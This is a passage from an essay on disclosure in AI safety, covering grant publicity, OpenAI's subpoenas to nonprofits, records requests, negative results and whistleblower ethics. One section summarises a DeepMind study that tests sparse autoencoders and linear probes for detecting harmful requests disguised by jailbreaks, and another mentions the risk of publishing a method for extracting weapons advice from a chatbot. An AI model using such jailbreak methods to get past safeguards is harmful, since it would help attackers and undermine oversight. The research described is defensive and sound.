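| UK Alignment Project | The guidance offers no anonymous route | An expert panel and the funders | No choice to make |

### What a public grant can cost

Some LTFF write-ups publicly assessed grantees' performance. In their report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues named a nonprofit that maintains AI safety websites and said some fund managers questioned the quality of its work. They called a video maker's recent productivity "rather low" and published his $71,000 stipend. They also relayed an unnamed senior figure's view that similar work by Anthropic was much more valuable than a third grantee's research.

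The fund had approved all three grants, and the write-ups also contained a good deal of praise. The fund did not name rejected applicants, whom the managers presumably rated lower. Years later, an employer who searches for a grantee's name may find both the criticism and the salary the grantee accepted.

The funder's name can also cause trouble for grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many critics. In the discussion under the fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023, one contributor wrote that most people who ask for privacy already belong to the movement's social circle but don't want this widely known. Someone early in their career may not yet know whether a future employer will dislike the movement. Once the grant is public, an opponent can also dismiss their research because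 of who paid for it.

Government grants bring more paperwork. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), published by the UK institute, describes monthly calls, milestone reports and a final evaluation. To use invented figures, six hours a month for a year plus 20 hours at the end would total 92 hours. At £40 an hour, that time would be worth £3,680, which is 7 percent of a £50,000 grant but 0.4 percent of a £1 million grant. The institute says it keeps reporting proportionate to a grant's value and length, which should reduce this difference.

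The institute also normally pays monthly in arrears. With a £50,000 grant over six months, the recipient has to cover more than £8,000 before the first payment arrives. A university can do that easily, but a two-person nonprofit may need the single advance payment that the institute allows in exceptional cases.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's door with a subpoena from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

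The same month, a sheriff's deputy interrupted dinner at the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode. In *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Krietzberg (2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. By Calvin's account, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, the company asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was supporting.

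At least seven nonprofits reported similar demands. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* describes requests for donor information and for every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Johnston has said OpenAI also wanted to know which of its former employees he had spoken to, what he had told them, and which congressional offices he had contacted.

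Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to learn who was funding these critics and whether they had coordinated with Musk. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He added that serving papers through a sheriff was standard, and that OpenAI had only commented on how SB 53 should fit with other standards, not opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest.

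A litigant can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for a campaign against it, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or a list of former employees who had talked to a watchdog. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk.

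The groups reported legal delays and said insurers had refused them coverage. A refusal can do more lasting damage than the subpoena, because the group then faces the next lawsuit without insurance. Suppose that answering a subpoena takes 100 hours of staff time (an invented figure). A one-person organisation loses 5 percent of its working year, while an institute with 50 staff loses 0.1 percent. The institute probably also has a lawyer to handle the demand and press staff to answer reporters. Johnston would have to stop monitoring AI companies to do both jobs himself.

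Calvin kept quiet until the governor signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. When he spoke out in October, some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the company's tactics, which Kwon defended. OpenAI completed its restructuring the same month. In 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* still listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the company.

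AIWI counts the subpoenas as active deterrence of disclosure, which assumes a motive that OpenAI denies. Whatever the motive, the demand for former employees' names could deter people, because a former employee who trusts a watchdog completely may still worry about what a court could make it hand over.

A complete public list of donors would have given these groups a quick answer to the question about Musk's money, but it would not have protected their correspondence. Keeping a grant private doesn't guarantee that a court won't obtain its details, either. Coefficient Giving reserves the right in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) to disclose information when it believes a subpoena or court order requires it.

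### Records requests to university researchers

American public-records laws let people request a public university's documents, which can include a professor's emails, without the legal proceeding that a subpoena requires. These laws mostly don't cover private universities and nonprofits, so two researchers with identical grants can face very different risks.

The best-known dispute concerns the climate scientist Michael Mann, who worked at the University of Virginia until 2005. In 2010 the state's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, demanded documents about Mann's research grants under a Virginia law against defrauding taxpayers, similar to the False Claims Act. The university fought the demand, and in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (2012), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorize Cuccinelli to make such demands of a state university.

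In 2011, a group called the American Tradition Institute requested Mann's emails under Virginia's records law. The university released some and withheld thousands. The Virginia Supreme Court again sided with the university in *American Tradition Institute v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (2014), holding that it could withhold unpublished research material. The court also let the university charge the institute for the time university staff spent deciding what to withhold.

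Mann's side won both cases, but winning took four years and required a university that had the lawyers and was willing to resist. Staff had to find and read years of correspondence from someone who had already left. A small state college might have handed over the emails. An AI safety researcher's emails could include messages from worried employees at AI companies, who never agreed to have their names in a public archive.

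Records requests can also uncover things the public ought to know. In 2015, emails obtained by the campaign group US Right to Know showed that the agriculture company Monsanto had given $25,000 to support a University of Florida scientist's public outreach on biotechnology. An AI company could support a friendly professor in the same way, and banning all requests for researchers' emails would make such support easier to hide.

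### The case for naming recipients

AI safety is a small field, and funders often know the people they fund. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* said that much of the fund's remaining money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it. That may be unavoidable when few people can judge the work, but outsiders can look for favouritism only if they know who received the money.

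Names also help readers judge research. The Alignment Project's funders include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which sells Anthropic's models. A reader of a study that favors Anthropic's methods would want to know whether Anthropic helped pay for it.

Grantees can also benefit. Manifund believes that early public comments from two of its regrantors helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raise more money from SFF. Linchuan Zhang, main author of the LTFF's 2023–24 report, became somewhat more sceptical of anonymous grants over that year. Zhang suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because public funding can be annoying, which is understandable for each of them but leaves everyone else less informed.

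Donors objected more strongly. When the LTFF made reports optional, several said they would be less willing to give, and one feared that donations would vanish into "mysterious black holes". Others raised the same objection after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement.

A contributor to the fund's discussion suggested letting donors earmark their gifts for public grants. Another replied that this would change very little, because the fund could pay for private grants out of everyone else's gifts. If 10 percent of spending is private, earmarking doesn't limit which grants the fund can make until more than 90 percent of donations are earmarked. But if 80 percent are earmarked, private grants use up half of the unrestricted money, and the donors who gave it may object. Earmarking would mostly let donors avoid feeling responsible for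 grants they can't see.

### How many grantees choose privacy

The LTFF's payout reports contain the best available figures. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives the figures for late 2021, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues give those for the next sixteen months.

| Period | Grants or grantees | Chose privacy | Share | Share of money |
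|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 34 | 2 | 6 percent | Not reported |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 52 | 16 percent | 12 percent |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | 38 | 27 percent | 25 percent |

The last row combines 25 grantees who wanted an anonymised report with 13 who wanted none. The first two rows count only people who asked for no report, so part of the rise may come from the change in categories. Some applicants had probably also just learned that they had a choice, and FTX's collapse in November 2022 gave people a new reason to distance themselves from the movement. Private grants tended to be smaller, averaging about $27,000 in the middle period, compared with $39,000 for the rest.

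These figures cover only people who applied and received grants. EA Funds made reports optional after several people said the reports were keeping them from applying. Applications rose afterwards, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. But the fund had also started accepting applications all year round, and interest in AI was growing quickly, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from making reports optional.

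A funder could run an experiment to test whether the prospect of being named deters applicants. Suppose it emails 2,000 eligible researchers and prominently tells a random half that they can stay anonymous. If 60 people in that half apply and 45 in the other, the message may have increased applications, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Several funders would have to pool their mailing lists to get a clear answer. A single fund could more easily publish its acceptance rates for public and private applications, which would give applicants some evidence about whether asking for privacy hurts their chances.

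### Anonymity, delay and consent

Anonymity prevents most of the personal harm that a published grant can cause, but a funder has to agree to it before publishing. Other websites copy grant databases, so deleting an entry later may not remove the name from the internet. The grant description also needs care. Zhang and colleagues wrote that one anonymous grantee had a rare combination of biosecurity understanding and a security mindset. In a small field, a detail like that could narrow the possibilities to a handful of people.

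A donor proposed a sensible compromise, in which the fund would publish its total spending on each kind of private grant, such as mental health support, without any names. Candid's *Share your grants data* describes a similar option for funders that report to its database: they can record many grants as a single sum to an anonymised recipient. Donors could then object to a whole category of spending but couldn't check for favouritism, so an independent reviewer should see the names. The compromise suits a $20,000 grant to a student better than a $500,000 grant to an institute, because the institute has more influence and can cope better with attention.

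Delaying publication of a grant is useful when the risk to the people named in it is temporary. Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for a grantee to make their own announcement, which lets a small group prepare before reporters call. A delay doesn't help someone who worries about what an employer will find in five years.

Asking grantees to consent to a write-up takes a funder very little effort. The Long-Term Future Fund said in its *May 2021* (2021) report that it showed its reports to grantees before publication. But a grantee who hopes for another grant may hesitate to object, and a funder that removes every sentence that grantees dislike will mislead its donors. A reasonable rule would let grantees correct facts, remove personal details and add a reply, but leave the funder's judgement of the work unchanged.

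### Paying for the burden

Funders can cover reporting time through the grant. The UK institute pays all eligible costs, including a share of finance and legal support, so an applicant can budget for the 92 hours in the earlier example. First-time applicants may not think to include this time, and a fixed allowance for grants below, say, £100,000 would spare them the calculation.

Legal demands are rarer and much more expensive, which makes them suitable for insurance. Imagine 200 grantees who each face a 1 percent chance a year of a demand that costs $50,000 to answer. A shared fund would need $500 a year for each of them, or $100,000 in total, a little over 1 percent of a typical LTFF grant. But such demands can arrive together. If a company subpoenaed seven members at once, the bill would be $350,000, or three and a half years of contributions, so the fund would need a large reserve from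 the start. (These numbers are invented.)

The arrangement would also have to keep funders out of the legal work. If one donor paid for and directed the defence of seven critics, the company could present this as evidence of the coordination it had alleged. An independent charity like those that advise AI employees could hold the money and let each grantee choose a lawyer. The charity could offer the same help to grantees whose names were never published, since a court can order them to produce documents too.

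## Publishing results that did not work

Many of the grants in the previous section pay for research, and research often fails. Researchers who report a failure, or negative result, are rarely sued, but they spend time that would usually earn them more credit on a successful project.

### What ten teams lose when one stays silent

Suppose a team spends three months on a method for detecting deception in AI models and finds that it fails. Ten other teams are about to try the same method, and each would need three months to reach the same conclusion. If the first team says nothing, the others will spend 30 team-months on it. Writing up the failure would take the first team one month. (All these numbers are invented.)

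Some of the repeated work would be useful, because the first team may have made a mistake and perhaps two of the ten should check the result. If the other eight move on, they save 24 months, but the first team gets none of that saving and spends a month writing. In the disclosure inequality, that month is the certain cost *c*, and the team's private benefit *B* may be little more than a few citations and some gratitude.

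The saving also shrinks quickly with delay. If the eight teams read about the failure a month after they start, they save 16 months between them, but if they read about it after three months, they save nothing.

Unpublished failures also make everyone else overconfident. If 20 teams test a method that has no effect, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, about one will find an effect by chance. If only that team publishes, every published result will support a method that doesn't work. *Registered Reports*, an early case for reforming psychology journals, points out that a failed attempt to repeat a finding can also reveal the conditions under which the effect holds.

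### How many null results reach print

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced what happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 conducted through TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass peer review. They emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments that had left no visible trace. Because they had a complete list of studies, they could calculate a disclosure rate, which most researchers who study disclosure cannot do.

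| Result | Share of the experiments | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (most hypotheses supported) | 41 percent | About 60 percent |
| Mixed | 37 percent | About 50 percent |
| Null (most hypotheses not supported) | 22 percent | About 20 percent |

Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null experiments. They wrote up the other 35 percent and published 20 percent of all the null experiments, so about 57 percent of the papers written on null results were published. Across all 221 experiments, 60 percent of the papers written were published. Once someone had written a paper, the result made no significant difference to whether it was published.

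We can't conclude that journals treat null results fairly, because authors presumably wrote up the null results they thought most publishable, and the ones they abandoned might have done worse. But journals can't publish papers that nobody sends them, so changing editors' habits won't help much unless authors also expect the change.

Twenty-six researchers who had not written up their null results explained why in detail. Fifteen believed that such results had no chance of publication, even when they found them interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, and readers of those papers would not learn that a better study had failed to support those hypotheses.

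### The penalty that researchers expect

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested how economists judge null results when everything else about a study is the same. In the experiment, 480 researchers from leading departments read short descriptions of four studies. In one, a university aid programme raised the share of students completing a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with the figure each participant saw assigned at random. The standard error, which measures how precise an estimate is, was 2.9 points in both versions. Only the larger effect was therefore statistically significant, although the two versions were equally informative.

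Participants rated the null versions' chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower, at roughly 43 percent instead of 57 percent. They also rated the null versions lower in quality and importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers judged the null estimates to be much less precise, even though the standard errors they saw were the same. At least part of the penalty therefore seems to come from a mistake in statistical reasoning.

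The penalty grew by another 6.3 points when the description included experts' predictions of a large effect. This is unfortunate, because a null result is most useful to people who expected an effect.

Only 3.4 percent of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and they were estimating whether hypothetical studies would be published. Their answers measure expectations rather than editors' decisions, but authors act on expectations when they decide whether to write up a result. But a fall in the expected chance of publication from 57 to 43 percent seems too small to explain why TESS researchers abandoned two thirds of their null results. If a month of writing is worthwhile at 57 percent, it will often be worthwhile at 43 percent, unless the finished paper is also worth less to its author. Many authors had probably lost interest, as some of them told Franco and colleagues.

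### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published one of the best-known negative results in AI safety, on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for reading a model's internal features. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. An SAE describes each list using a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each entry matches a concept people can understand.

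Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including when a jailbreak disguised it. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal numbers. After training on 4,046 examples, they tested both methods on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

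The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A classifier that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could fit them, but it did noticeably worse on the new examples. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The DeepMind team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, based on its own study and several parallel ones. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) described the team's move towards research that it can check against measurable tasks on today's models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs against random baselines, cites the DeepMind result, so other researchers are evidently using it.

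Publication also exposed the result to criticism. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe on this task. He thought the experiment showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs. He still considered it valuable, and the forum's curators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. A reader deciding whether to work on SAEs is better off having both the result and the objection than having neither.

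The DeepMind team didn't think the findings were a good fit for a paper, so it posted them as a series of short write-ups, which took less work to write. Google DeepMind had used the same format for an earlier progress update, which included negative results and replications that did not yet meet its bar for a paper.

### What the same choice costs a student

The DeepMind post had eight authors, who worked for a well-known company and could move on to other projects. A student or independent researcher may have only one or two projects to show an employer. Suppose a student on a three-month fellowship discovers in week ten that a method has failed, and a careful write-up would take four weeks. To publish the result, the student has to work two weeks without pay, and the paper may impress admissions committees less than a modest success would.

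Readers may also blame the student for the failure, whereas they would suspect the method if a large, experienced team couldn't make it work. In the earlier example, if only two of the ten teams trust a student's report and drop the method, publication saves six months instead of 24. Publishing is therefore a greater burden for the student than for a large team, and the public benefits less from it.

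Making a negative result convincing is also hard work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs against simpler methods on several tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with. This discouraged the researchers, who wanted SAEs to win. Less careful researchers could have stopped at the weaker comparison and published a positive result sooner.

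Their persistence led to a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, lists the paper among its fellows' work, so a negative result can help someone early in their career. But the co-authors included established researchers such as Nanda, and a student working alone would have found it harder to get the same attention.

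It is probably more common for a negative result to get only a brief mention in a larger paper. In the discussion that Marks joined, another researcher recalled work from the 2023 MATS programme on the simple methods that SAE researchers later neglected. That work showed that linear probes classify well but mostly rely on spurious patterns, and that the directions they find can't be used to steer a model. The results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the researcher thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have helped.

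### When the employer decides what to publish

Researchers at AI companies who are willing to publish an unwelcome finding may still need permission. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. They also held back research on weaknesses in competitors' models, including OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

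DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to wider research. A company can reasonably keep a valuable technique from its rivals for six months. But a negative result delayed that long would come too late in the ten-team example, where the other teams need only three months to repeat the failure.

The SAE post shows that DeepMind staff could still publish disappointing results in 2025. But the post criticised a research method common to many groups, and it used Google's openly available Gemma model. A finding that Gemini was less safe than a competitor would presumably have been much harder to get through review.

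One DeepMind researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer". Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the lab hired about twelve people for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, says the lab's tighter publishing rules may have contributed to the fall. The rules probably explain only part of it, because rivals were also offering large sums of cash and shares that could soon be very valuable.

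OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), sources told *WIRED* that the company had become reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left over the issue, wrote that his team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but, as the leading AI developer, also had to take responsibility for outcomes.

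Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names a paper that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's reasons were good. But the complaint goes back to at least 2024. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, cited publishing constraints when he left that year, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work).

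Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a company tests a safeguard 20 times, and it works in 12 tests and fails in eight. If the company publishes all the successes and two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 86 percent instead of 60 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

Outside evaluators could correct this, but companies may control their publications too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control in private negotiations, because evaluators working inside them might reveal trade secrets. One source told Reuters that the information companies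 most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risks.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each gave Reuters a narrower account of what they wanted. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's disclosure rule is a useful minimum because it lets evaluators tell readers that something is missing.

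### Registered reports

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results:

1. The researchers submit their question and method before they collect data.
2. Reviewers suggest changes, and the journal either rejects the plan or promises to publish the study.
3. The researchers carry out the plan.
4. The journal publishes the paper whatever the result, provided that they followed the plan or justified any changes.

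An author who gets a null result already has an accepted paper and only has to finish writing it, which removes the main fear that TESS researchers described.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. The researchers call reduced bias in the registered reports a plausible reason for the difference.

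The 96 percent figure is suspicious on its own. Studies often have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, such studies would support only about 80 percent of them. Either psychologists run unusually sensitive studies and are almost always right, or many failures are never published.

The gap between 96 and 44 percent doesn't prove how much registered reports help, because nobody assigned the format at random. Researchers may choose it for riskier ideas, or to recheck findings they already doubt. Suppose 80 percent of the hypotheses in ordinary research are true, but only half of those in registered reports. If studies have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is none, honest reporting would give 65 percent positive results in ordinary research and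 42.5 percent in registered reports. Under these invented assumptions, more than 20 points of the 52-point gap would come from differences in the hypotheses tested.

Publishing a plan in advance may achieve much less if no journal has promised to publish the results. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The proportion of positive results was no lower in the preregistered studies. Studies weren't randomly assigned in this comparison either, but it suggests that the guarantee of publication matters more than the plan.

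Registered reports suit some kinds of AI safety research better than others. A researcher exploring a new model may change the question every week, and the model may be obsolete before reviewers reply. The format works better for a large, planned test of whether a safeguard reduces harm. Registration could also make company censorship more visible. When a company lets its staff register a study publicly, readers will notice if the results never appear.

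### Tracks, prizes and paid write-ups

Franco and colleagues recommend creating high-status outlets for null results. A dedicated workshop or conference track could accept short papers quickly, which would reduce authors' work and the delay, but employers might treat these papers as second-class publications. A leading conference could avoid this by reviewing negative results in its main programme, as happened with Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. It would tell reviewers to ask whether the test was sound and whether anyone had been likely to use the method.

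A prize gives a few authors money and public recognition, but the average payment is small, as with bounties. If 200 people compete for a total of $50,000, each can expect $250. A badly designed prize could also encourage people to test methods that nobody expected to work. To discourage this, judges could ask experts to predict the results in advance and favour null results that surprised them. Participants in Chopra and colleagues' study penalised those null results most.

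*Preregistration in practice* studies a prize that is the nearest thing to a measured example. The prize rewarded researchers for registering a plan, whatever they found, so it is weak evidence about a prize for publishing failures.

The same $50,000 could instead pay ten researchers $5,000 each to write up failures that the funder already knows about. This suits students and independent researchers best, because they know before they start that they will be paid. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders do the opposite and penalize researchers who don't write up their results. Withholding the last 10 percent of a $42,000 grant, for example, would give the grantee a $4,200 incentive. But a grantee without savings might then be unable to pay rent in the final month, so an extra payment would be fairer.

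| Remedy | What changes for the author | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Acceptance comes before the result | Slow, and unsuited to exploratory work |
| Workshop or track | Less writing and a likelier acceptance | May carry little prestige |
| Prize | A small chance of money and recognition | Most entrants get nothing |
| Paid write-up | Certain payment for the time | May fund reports that nobody needs |

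Funders are also well placed to test whether paying works, because they know which of their projects failed. A funder with 100 failed projects could offer a random half of the researchers money to write up their results. If 30 of those 50 published and only 18 of the others did, the payments would very probably have increased publication. The 12 additional reports would have cost $150,000, or $12,500 each. In the ten-team example, one such report saves 24 months of work.

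## What disclosers are owed, and who should pay

Few people would object to paying a student to write up a failed experiment. Paying an engineer to report an employer's dangerous conduct is more controversial, partly because the engineer may have a duty to report it anyway. There are four common positions on what whistleblowers should get.

### Duty, repayment, reward or audit

Some people hold that disclosing serious dangers is a duty and that payment taints it. Someone who stands to gain may exaggerate, which gives a regulator or jury less reason to believe even an honest account. British regulators have long opposed paying whistleblowers. *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024) describes a 2014 note in which the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority argued against rewards in finance. They feared, among other things, that traders would entrap one another, that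 staff would bypass their employers' reporting systems, and that only a few whistleblowers would ever be paid. Three Australian parliamentary inquiries between 1989 and 2009 also rejected rewards, for ethical and cultural reasons.

This argument works better against profit than against repayment. Firefighters have a duty to enter burning buildings, and people don't think less of them for drawing a salary or claiming compensation for an injury.

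Other people favour compensating disclosers for their losses but not rewarding them beyond that. They reason that doing the right thing shouldn't ruin anyone, and that nobody should get rich from someone else's wrongdoing. The EU's whistleblower directive comes close to this approach. But disclosers can't count on being repaid, since most American retaliation claims fail.

Because of that uncertainty, supporters of rewards think a chance of profit has to make up for the risk of an uncompensated loss. They also think information that prevents great harm is worth paying for in any case. Lockhart writes that reward programmes treat whistleblowers mainly as sources of intelligence, whose information matters more than their motives. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, served two and a half years in prison for his part in tax evasion, and the US government paid him $104 million for exposing it.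 Antoine Deltour, an auditor who revealed how Luxembourg helped companies avoid tax, received a prize from the European Parliament. He also received a suspended prison sentence and spent years getting it overturned.

Those outcomes would be absurd as a judgement of what each man deserved. They make more sense if the American government was buying information it could use to recover billions of dollars in tax. Lockhart is broadly sympathetic to rewards but concludes that they work only alongside arrangements that compensate and protect all whistleblowers.

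The last position is that society shouldn't rely on individuals taking such risks at all. Its supporters want companies to routinely report incidents and admit auditors, so that dangers can become known without anyone having to accuse an employer.

One can support a duty to disclose, full repayment and compulsory audits all at once. The main disagreement is about profit, and it matters most where repayment is unreliable and auditors are likely to miss things.

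### De George's conditions and Davis's paradoxes

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a test for when an employee may go public about a dangerous product, and when the employee must. *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes his rule of thumb for engineers in large companies, which has five parts:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors.
3. If the superiors did nothing useful, the employee has tried every channel inside the company, including the board.
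4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

If the first three are true, going public is permissible. It becomes a duty only if all five are.

The safety engineer whose company plans to test a hacking model in a weak environment can't work through every internal channel if the test is next Tuesday. The documents that would convince an outsider are probably confidential, and nobody can know whether publicity would stop the test. On De George's account, the engineer therefore has no duty to go public and might not even be permitted to. But De George was writing about public disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator does less damage to the company if the engineer is wrong, so it seems reasonable to require less evidence and fewer internal attempts before making one.

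Many writers base the duty on a general principle. Ethics Sage's *when should you blow the whistle* summarises the "standard theory" as an obligation to prevent serious harm to others when this costs you little. The philosopher Michael Davis thought the theory fitted real whistleblowers badly. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis uses "paradox" to mean a real inconsistency between the theory and what we know about whistleblowing. He described three:

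- The paradox of burden is that whistleblowers usually pay a heavy price. A duty that applies only when the cost is small would apply to almost none of them.
- The paradox of missing harm is that many admired whistleblowers exposed wrongdoing that threatened no serious harm of the kind the theory has in mind.
- The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers often prevent nothing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified publicly only after it had exploded.

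Davis's alternative bases the duty to speak on complicity. Employees should speak if they are voluntary members of an organisation, believe justifiably and correctly that it is doing serious wrong, and would contribute to that wrong through their work if they kept quiet. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts this view, which focuses on the distribution of guilt, with views that focus on preventing harm. On Davis's view, an engineer who wrote the safety case for a dangerous test would have a much stronger duty than a colleague in payroll who overheard a conversation about it. Resigning quietly might not end the engineer's duty, because the company could go on using the safety case.

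A. David Kline replied in *On Complicity Theory* (2006) that Davis's paradoxes rest on misreadings of the standard theory and of the famous cases. He also argued that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers. This second objection matters for compensation because strangers have a good reason to share the cost of a disclosure that protects them, but it is hard to see why they should pay for one that only keeps the engineer from being complicit. The two theories could both be partly right. Complicity may explain why this engineer in particular has to speak, and harm prevention may explain why other people should contribute.

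Disclosure can also do harm. Delmas (2015) treats unauthorised leaks of government secrets as presumptively wrong, but asks what conditions could justify them. An employee of an AI company who publishes a working method for getting weapons advice from a chatbot creates a similar problem, because the warning may help an attacker. The employee's duty would usually be to tell the developer or a regulator without making the method public.

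### Can compensation restore a duty?

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the demotions, dismissals and imprisonment that whistleblowers face make whistleblowing supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. If so, someone who stays silent for fear of these penalties has done nothing wrong.

If the cost is all that stands between a person and a duty, removing the cost should bring the duty back. The engineer in the first worked example faced a certain cost of 10,000 and an expected loss from retaliation of 60,000. Suppose morality requires people in the engineer's position to bear up to 20,000 (an invented limit). The total of 70,000 is far above it. If *w* is the chance of full repayment, the engineer has to speak when

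$$10{,}000 + 60{,}000(1 - w) \le 20{,}000$$

That means a chance of at least 83 percent. If the chance is one in four, as American retaliation claims suggest, the expected cost is still 55,000, and the engineer may stay silent.

Compensation can restore an employee's duty to disclose, but only if it is far more reliable than it is now. If a government passes a weak law and then blames employees for keeping quiet, it is asking them to take a risk it has barely reduced. Money can't repay some losses, so the only way to deal with those is to protect employees better beforehand.

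The limit on how much someone should have to lose to disclose a danger should presumably rise with the stakes. Someone who has good evidence that a model could help kill thousands of people can't excuse silence by pointing to a modest legal bill. The limit should also depend on what the person has left afterwards. A researcher who loses $1.5 million in unvested shares but moves to another well-paid job may still be richer than most people, while an annotator who loses $13,000 may be unable to pay the rent.

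Make-whole compensation is awkward because it pays the most to people who had the most. A $10 million fund could repay five researchers who each lost $2 million in shares, or replace a year's pay for 250 annotators earning $40,000 each. A court that orders a company to repay what it wrongly took should ignore the victim's wealth, but a public or charitable fund doesn't have to, and could reasonably cap each payment.

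### Unrequested help in civil law

Disclosers act for others without being asked, as neighbours sometimes do. Suppose your neighbour is on holiday, a pipe bursts in their house, and you pay a plumber €300 to stop the flood. In many civil-law countries, where private law rests on codes influenced by Roman law, you could recover the money from your neighbour under a doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, or management of another's affairs.

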